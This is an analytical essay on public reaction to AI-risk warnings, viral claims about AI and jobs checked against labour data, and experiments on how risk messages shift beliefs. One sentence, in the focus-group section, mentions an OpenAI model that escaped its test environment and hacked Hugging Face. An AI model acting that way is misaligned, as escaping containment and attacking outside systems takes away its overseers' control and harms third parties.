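News coverage lasted longer. On 13 September Coxon appeared on political programmes in Britain and the United States, and told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened". On 18 September Sharp (2026) still complained in *Some of All Fears* about ten days of "absurd and irresponsible" discussion. By 24 September Bode wrote about the news cycle in the past tense in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. One writer's choice of tense is a poor measure of attention. Daily counts of news stories and of searches for Coxon's name would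 be much better.

Politicians reacted quickly to Coxon's post, but some were already acting on AI risk. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one piece of legislation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". But Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, that they planned to ban superintelligence, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). They formally introduced the plan to the public on 23 September. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried more about losing the AI race. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported on 5 October that Coxon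 would testify that day as the New York City Council considered its own package of AI bills.

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern in public concern that he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever is causing the problem. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. The original problem then gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest. Downs thought it would still get more attention than before the cycle began, partly because any agencies and programmes created at the height of concern usually survive.

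The Coxon episode fits parts of Downs's account. Experts had worried for years before the public took much notice, and arguments about the cost of slowing down began within days. But there was little of the early optimism Downs described. Forlini complained that readers felt anxious and had no idea what to do. Downs also expected attention to fade when a problem stopped being exciting, but AI companies keep producing discoveries and incidents that could revive interest.

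The fall in views doesn't confirm the cycle, because nearly every viral post fades within days, whatever happens to the issue it was about. Downs described changes that usually take years. By the end of November, less than three months had passed since Coxon's resignation, too little time to tell whether concern about AI would settle at a higher level than before.

It's just as hard to tell whether the post changed anyone's mind. SmarterArticles argues that belief in the danger rose while behaviour didn't change, but the polls it compares used different questions. Its main evidence of inaction is a London protest that drew about 300 people in February, more than six months before Coxon resigned. Many of the 169 million views may have come from people who already agreed with him, thought he was absurd, or scrolled past without reading, since X would have counted them all the same way.

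## Viral claims about jobs and the economy, checked against the figures

Viral claims about work and business are easier to test than Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which no current figure can confirm or refute. Surveys and labour figures can show whether a claim about the present is roughly right, and whether the economy is moving in the direction a forecast predicts.

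### Half of entry-level office jobs

In the best-known forecast, from an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The reporters call this a "white-collar bloodbath", a phrase they never quote Amodei using.

Other publications made the forecast sound more certain. Amodei had said "could", but the headline of SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) uses "set to", and the headline of Shein's *Anthropic CEO* (2025) uses "will soon take". The headline of a blog post, *Anthropic CEO warns AI will destroy half of all white-collar jobs* (2025), also omits "entry-level", though the text includes it.

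Dropping "entry-level" from a claim about half of entry-level white-collar jobs makes it much bigger. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, and half of that total is about 16 million. If one in five were entry-level, a share invented for illustration, half of the entry-level jobs would be about 3.2 million.

The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 3.2 million more unemployed would add only about two percentage points to the unemployment rate. For the rate to reach 10%, AI would have to destroy many jobs above entry level too, or the original forecast would need a much broader definition of white-collar work.

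Axios offered little evidence for the numbers. The layoffs it listed at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike come to 8,000 jobs, and it acknowledged that people were then using AI mainly to help with their work rather than to automate it. Amodei had a commercial interest, since companies that believe him may buy AI to replace staff. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's products. But he also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, which would cost Anthropic money.

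Amodei has taken several positions on AI and jobs, and people can choose which to quote. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how he turned in May 2026 to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using something more efficiently can increase total demand for it. Suppose AI lets a lawyer draft ten contracts in the time that one used to take. If lower prices lead clients to order ten times as many contracts, firms need as many lawyers as before, but if clients order only five times as many, firms need half as many lawyers. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which would leave less time for demand to grow. In June he warned again that job losses could be lasting.

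His original forecast runs until May 2030, and even then it may be impossible to say whether he was wrong, because he said that AI "could" do this without saying how likely it was. If he meant a 25% chance, then by his own estimate a healthy job market in 2030 would be the most likely outcome.

### What the labour figures show so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, well below the range Amodei gave. But Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the labour force, and it doesn't count anyone who has stopped looking for work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", while others were alarmed. A creator could use the same report to claim that AI is destroying jobs or that it isn't. CBS News' *U.S. labor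 market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

To isolate AI's effect, researchers compare workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks (exposed occupations) with workers in other occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the largest American payroll company. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude in their work. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published on X.

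| | Workers compared | Effect on jobs | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22 to 25, in more and less exposed occupations | 16% relative decline; none among experienced workers | Most of the adjustment is in jobs, not pay |
| Edlich and Slok | 321 occupations, before and after 2023 | None detected | 6.7% decline in real wage growth |
| McCrory | Jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate, and other jobs | No relative rise in unemployment | Not covered |

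A relative decline of 16% doesn't mean that 16% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment rose from 100 to 110 in less exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 92.4 in exposed ones, the relative decline would be 16%, although employment in the exposed occupations fell by only 7.6%. Employers can produce the whole difference just by hiring fewer people.

The findings on jobs are compatible. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, losing 16% of them reduces its total employment by about 1.3%, which is easy to miss. People who never got an office job may also have found other work or gone back to school, in which case they wouldn't raise the unemployment rate. McCrory himself says that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles has softened.

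The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that employers have mostly adjusted employment rather than pay, while Edlich and Slok think firms are holding down wages instead of cutting staff. Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among low-paid workers and none among top earners, which is surprising for a technology that mainly does office work. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic. If that growth then slowed more in exposed occupations for a reason unrelated to AI, their method would wrongly count the difference as an effect of AI.

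The researchers' employers and data also matter. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm. McCrory works for Anthropic, which has reason to want people to be calm about job losses and confident in its products. Both analyses use records from Claude, whose users may not be typical of people who use AI at work.

#### The missing 1.5 million jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that supports retraining, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The two groups think most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

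This gives some support to warnings about office jobs, but 1.5 million is less than 1% of the labour force. Even if AI were the only cause and everyone affected were looking for work, unemployment would be far below 10%.

The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment had naturally grown half a percentage point more slowly each year from 2019, the estimate of missing jobs would fall by about 1.1 million. Growth might have slowed because there were fewer people to hire. By Rainey's figures, the labour force shrank by a million in the past year.

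AI can hardly have started the decline. According to Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), the main white-collar industries began losing jobs in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. The institute also blames overhiring during the pandemic. AI may have become a bigger cause since then, but the total doesn't show how much of the gap it explains. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers another report, which concluded that AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

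RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it started with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A serious but manageable threat to jobs is a good reason to fund such work. Still, RAISE US warns in its report that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

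The report's figures on entry-level jobs are much milder than Amodei's forecast. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the wider economy, it barely changed. But online postings are an imperfect guide to hiring. *Online job ads can understate small employers' share of hiring opportunities* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research showing that small workplaces advertise fewer of their openings online. If large companies cut entry-level hiring first, the postings will exaggerate the national decline.

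Call centres are one of the clearest tests, because chatbots can already do much of their work. In October 2026, Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. The Philippine industry's association says that the country's contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

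### An essay that 80 million views didn't test

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, posted a 5,000-word essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X. Fortune republished a version of it as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). In that version, he compares the moment to February 2020, when most people didn't realize how much Covid was about to change their lives.

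The post "Something Big Is Happening" had 20 million views within a day, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, and Wikipedia's article on it gives a later total of more than 80 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation post got about a million views in the same month. X had not yet released its May 2026 ranking code, so a post about AI could reach tens of millions of views without it.

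Few of those views can have come from people who finished the essay. Malik (2026), in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, admits to starting and stopping a dozen times. Most people probably learned what the essay said from short quotations, which could be misleading. *Review of Something Big Is Happening* (2026) quotes Shumer as saying that "if your job is on a screen, AI is coming for it". He had written that AI was coming for significant parts of such jobs, which could mean that an accountant loses the dullest third of the work but keeps the job.

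Shumer's main evidence was his own experience with new models, one of which, he wrote, seemed to show "judgment" and "taste". Such impressions can be an early sign of real change, and AI did become much more capable during 2026, but impressions can't show how quickly employers will respond. Covid emptied offices within weeks, whereas eight months after Shumer's essay the US layoff rate was 1%, close to its historic low, according to Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*.

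Shumer's company, OthersideAI, sells an AI writing assistant. He told CNBC his core message was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI, and Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, reads the essay as a call to adopt it more urgently. Fear of being left behind helps sell software, so the post can be both a warning and a promotion. This doesn't mean Shumer was insincere, and in an interview that QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) reproduces, he said he had not meant to frighten people. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, accept that AI can do complex tasks at record speed but call the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible.

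### A scenario that investors treated as news

Less than two weeks later, a piece of fiction about AI and jobs appeared to move the stock market. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday 22 February. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, those workers spend less, and companies respond to falling sales by replacing more of them to cut costs.

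The preface reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction", but Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) ran the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". Similarly, Anthropic outlined three possible levels of disruption to the job market in September, but the headline of Jassem's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) gives a single stark figure.

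Linas says in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that 16 million people read Citrini's memo on X, although X counts views, not readers. Linas also says that the investor Michael Burry shared the memo with the comment "And you think I'm bearish". On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 821 points. IBM's shares fell nearly 13% and DoorDash's fell 6.6%.

Linas writes that the memo moved the Dow, and DePorre (2026) calls it the main reason for the selling. But another columnist at TheStreet Pro also blames Donald Trump's tariffs and competition from Anthropic, and traces the fall in cybersecurity shares to the previous Friday, before the memo came out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says more cautiously that the fall may have been "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

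The S&P 500 lost a little over 1% that day. Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors needn't have believed it. If they thought the scenario would reduce share prices by 38%, raising its probability by only three percentage points would lead them to value shares about 1.1% lower.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the reaction with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The comparison may be more apt than he intended, because the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, greatly exaggerated that panic.

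The memo's writers may also have stood to gain from it. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* identifies them as James van Geelen, who runs Citrini, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. Attention brings a research firm subscribers, and an investor could profit by betting against companies before criticizing them. Citrini said it had not bet against the companies whose shares fell.

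Most of the scenario is set in the future, but its AI-caused layoffs begin in early 2026. Some companies did mention AI when they cut staff that year, yet layoffs across the economy stayed unusually low throughout. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal to the scenario within days (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* starts from the same premise of ever more capable AI but ends in a boom instead of a crash. Both stories are internally consistent, so the outcome depends on their other assumptions, such as how people spend the money that AI saves them.

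### The 95% of projects that earned nothing

A claim that AI was failing spread just as easily. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's NANDA research project, reported that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organizations were "getting zero return". In many headlines, this became a claim that 95% of AI pilots were failing.

The report's wording contributed to the confusion. In one sentence, the 95% refers to organizations. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes another sentence, in which 5% of pilots earn millions and the vast majority have "no measurable P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss). A pilot that saves $50,000 a year fits neither group well.

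A useful project can easily have no visible effect on profits. If AI saves 100 employees two hours a week for 48 weeks a year, and their time costs $50 an hour, the company gains $480,000 worth of time. For a company with $200 million in revenue, that is 0.24% of revenue, far less than the normal variation from year to year. The company also gains no cash unless it uses the time for something valuable.

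The report also says 60% of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for specific business tasks, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use. By those figures, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one.

Accounts of the evidence also differ. The report describes interviews at 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, while *MIT report*, a news article, mentions 150 interviews with executives and a survey of 350 employees. Neither sample is large enough to give a precise failure rate for the whole economy. Hardly anyone repeated the lead author's comment to reporters that some large companies and young startups were "really excelling" with AI.

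A more misleading omission is that the 95% figure covers only formal investments. If an employee finishes a report twice as fast with a chatbot that the company didn't pay for, that gain doesn't count. Fortune (2025) reported that workers at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need better systems.

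More recent figures suggest that the claim was right in direction but too extreme. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, which leaves 63% with none. The survey isn't strictly comparable with the claim, because an executive's impression that AI has helped is a lower standard than a measurable return.

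Limited use may explain some of the disappointment. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. A company is unlikely to see a large change in profits from a tool that most of its staff seldom or never use.

### Booms and easy money

Good news about AI and jobs needs the same scrutiny. In September 2026 The Economist ran the headline "The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here", which appears in Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*. Some evidence supports it. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI, and builders added 8,000. Irwin reports that job openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both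 among the fields that people think AI threatens most.

Those two increases add up to more than the national rise of 214,000, so openings in the rest of the economy must have fallen. An opening isn't a new job, either, and the hiring rate didn't change. One good month is also weak evidence about a decline that has lasted for years.

The supposed boom for workers without degrees is another case where a real change has several explanations. The Burning Glass Institute found that the gap in unemployment between them and graduates had shrunk. Commentators celebrated, but *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) questions their interpretation. If unemployment rises from 3% to 4% among graduates and stays at 5% for everyone else, the gap halves but nobody is better off.

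The same forecast can supply both optimistic and alarming headlines. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, and that about 11 million workers (with a range of 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupations. A creator could fairly summarize part of the report as "AI will create more jobs than it destroys" or as "AI could force 11 million Americans out of their occupations", and can choose whichever the audience prefers.

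Claims that anyone can make easy money with AI are about the present, so buyers could check them if sellers published their customers' results, but few sellers do. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ascend Ecom of defrauding customers of at least $25 million. According to the agency, the company promised that its AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops, but almost none of them earned the promised income.

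Some people do make money this way, and a video of one real payout can mislead viewers even if everything in it is true. If 1,000 people try a method and ten succeed, ten truthful videos can make it look reliable, because the other 990 have little reason to post.

Low advertising rates also explain why so many creators sell courses on making AI videos instead of relying on ad revenue from the videos themselves. At 0.55 cents a view, a channel of AI-made videos needs about 1.8 million views to earn $10,000, while a creator selling a $200 course needs only 50 customers.

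## Experiments on what messages about AI risk do to beliefs

The view counts for Coxon's post and Shumer's essay don't measure whether either changed anyone's mind. Controlled experiments can test this, but few researchers have run them on messages about AI risk. Others have used weaker methods that measure different things, such as asking people which message would move them to act or surveying an audience before and after a talk.

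### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics such as Gebru and Bender say that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis and test it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; Study 2, in May, had 3,000, half American and half British; and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

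In each study, some people read five headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be.

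The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed these ratings. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant at the 5% level after adjustment for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12* |
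| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

A rise of 0.28 is modest, equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up by one point and the rest not changing. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question about catastrophe, the rise was 0.31. That is only about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after adjustment.

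The headlines about extinction did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harms. If anything, people thought it slightly more capable.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is harder to reconcile with the paper's title. After reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The same readers tended to rate these harms as more likely. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may expect plenty of biased software but think it matters less by comparison, which is fairly close to what the critics fear.

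Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, though the questions differed. People rated one randomly chosen immediate harm in Study 2 and all of them in Study 3. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points. Allowing for chance, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.05. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

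The impact scale may not be very reliable. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated the two roughly equal in impact. Few people can really think that misinformation would be as bad as human extinction, so many participants probably weren't using the scale to compare the two.

Rating scales also let people worry about every risk at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. A campaign for a law on superintelligence could displace a bill on biased hiring software even if no voter became less concerned about bias. Merve Hickok's complaint that policymakers give too little attention to civil rights is about this kind of crowding out, which an experiment in which people read one set of headlines can't test.

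The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, now says he was wrong about both individual opinion and politics. He thinks campaigners on the two kinds of risk have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate. Others still disagree, and settling the question would take evidence from legislatures and newsrooms.

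### Which messages people say would move them

Campaigners usually want people to act, which takes more than changing their survey ratings. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for example by writing to a representative or adding their name to a petition. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation.

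Each person saw 15 randomly chosen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate every message highly. The simplest version of a message's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as most compelling, minus the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. A message that appeared 100 times and was picked as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times would score 25.

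Each set has one best and one worst message, so the average score is about zero. A message that moves everyone who reads it can still score below zero if the other messages move them more.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored very well, and their scores varied the least. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its persuasive tactic, but they had only three messages to represent each theme. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist, while its other two messages averaged about zero.

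Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about the cost of living make job losses feel immediate, and that people on both political sides care about children's safety. People also engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

They also suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have a poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth, which makes a sudden leap in AI's abilities seem unrealistic. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. People may simply think extinction is unlikely. Reminders of death can also be effective. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion, an effect that Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to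 memories of Hiroshima and the Second World War.

The high score for jobs may also overstate how much people would act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Nobody in the message test had to sign or send anything, and people can be poor judges of what would make them act.

The authors are also promoting a strategy. They want public pressure over everyday harms to produce safety testing, audits and liability rules, which they hope would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A low score for extinction supports that strategy. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

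#### The case for saying it plainly

ControlAI, the British group that paid for the SciShow episode, takes almost the opposite view. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that most people easily understand the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) once somebody explains it, and that hardly anyone has tried to explain it. They advise, "Just tell the truth!" They report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers and 120 lawmakers who publicly support their campaign. In Britain, they count 21 public statements about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by lawmakers they had already briefed.

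These figures and the message test measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Trippenbach and colleagues asked the public to compare short messages, while ControlAI counts what politicians do after a conversation about a single subject. A message can also be unpopular and still recruit committed supporters. For example, if a message about extinction persuades 5 people in 100 to campaign and bores the other 95, it will do badly in a test of preferences. A message about jobs that everybody mildly likes will do much better, even if it produces no campaigners.

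ControlAI's evidence has no comparison group. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be interested, and some might have spoken out anyway. The same lawmaker may have attended several meetings, so dividing 120 by 300 wouldn't give a success rate. To find out whether extinction is the best subject, ControlAI would have to randomly assign lawmakers to hear about extinction, jobs or children, then ask all of them to support the same measure.

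Even that experiment might not settle the disagreement, because the two groups want their messages to achieve different things. ControlAI seeks an international ban on developing superintelligence, and Miotti and colleagues think that a vague dislike of AI would produce only half-measures. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns about everyday harms might stall at minor reforms, such as age limits on chatbots. If only a ban would prevent catastrophe, as ControlAI believes, a popular message that leads to age limits has failed, but if testing and liability rules would reduce the danger considerably, the more popular message may be the better choice.

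Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to name the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and it counts how many people mention AI or something similar, such as robots. This measures whether the danger comes to mind without prompting, but not how likely people think it is, since someone who lists AI after nuclear war and a pandemic may think all three are close to impossible.

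#### Combining the two approaches

Campaigners can cover both jobs and extinction in one message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they are hearing.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) concludes that one argument for safety guardrails worked with all four groups. The argument starts with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophes.

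Starting with current problems is a plausible way to make a remote catastrophe feel less abstract. But focus groups are usually too small to represent the public, and listeners' reactions may not last until the next day. To show that this order makes the catastrophe more convincing, someone would also have to test the same material in a different order.

### An hour at Harvard

A longer discussion might change people's views more than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*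 (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, while the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The ranges make some changes look bigger than they were, since a person who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved by 20 points. The table shows the results by how much people said they had known about the subject.

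| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had known nothing about the subject. People who knew a little moved up the most. The experts' average fell only because two of the ten moved down. Two people are too few to show that experts in general react this way.

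Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the rise as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but the new estimates weren't necessarily more accurate. The experiment with physics videos showed that people can feel just as sure after a misleading explanation.

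Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. That is strong evidence that the answers shifted upwards, but without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change was due to Soares's arguments. Some people may have felt they should give a higher answer after listening to him for an hour, even though their answers were anonymous.

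The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, compared with 5% for a similar question in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have been less likely to answer the second one.

The pattern by familiarity may be exaggerated because the survey asked people only after the event how much they had known before it. Someone whose mind had just changed might have concluded that they had known very little, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are. Soares also had an interest in the outcome, as he was the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study.

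### Four readings for AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) did use a comparison group, but for a much shorter intervention. The survey randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about dangerous technology: an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction, served as a baseline.

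The 111 participants were mostly academic researchers in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including one that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

The experiment was too small to show that AI experts are harder to persuade than ordinary readers. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Even if people's answers before and after reading were strongly correlated, at 0.8, a comparison between one warning and the WIRED article would probably miss any effect smaller than about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The headlines about extinction moved ordinary readers by only 0.25 to 0.28 points, so the survey could have missed an equally large effect on experts.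 Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Among participants who knew fairly well what "scalable oversight" was (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field thinks such results suggest that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

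But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI safety, where people are likely to be worried and well read. At Harvard, by contrast, people's familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to the estimates they gave before the talk.

The experts also disagreed about what counted as evidence. They found Russell's text the most convincing, though the differences were small. Some complained about readings that extended a trend on a graph into the future, and critics made the same complaint about the AI 2027 scenario. An expert who rejects that kind of argument is unlikely to change their mind after reading a more vivid version of it.

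### Creators as messengers

Headlines and short readings come from strangers, but people may watch the same creator for months and come to feel that they know them. Researchers call this one-sided bond a parasocial relationship. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such creators can change political views. The experiment wasn't about AI, but it followed people for much longer than any of the experiments on AI messages did.

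The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged some participants to follow five progressive creators who mostly discussed politics. They encouraged others to follow five who mostly posted about subjects like food or fashion but occasionally made videos about public policy from a progressive perspective. A placebo group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics, and a control group received no recommendations.

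A recommendation alone had little effect on what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about their creators' videos. The researchers asked only about non-political content to avoid teaching politics through the quiz. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

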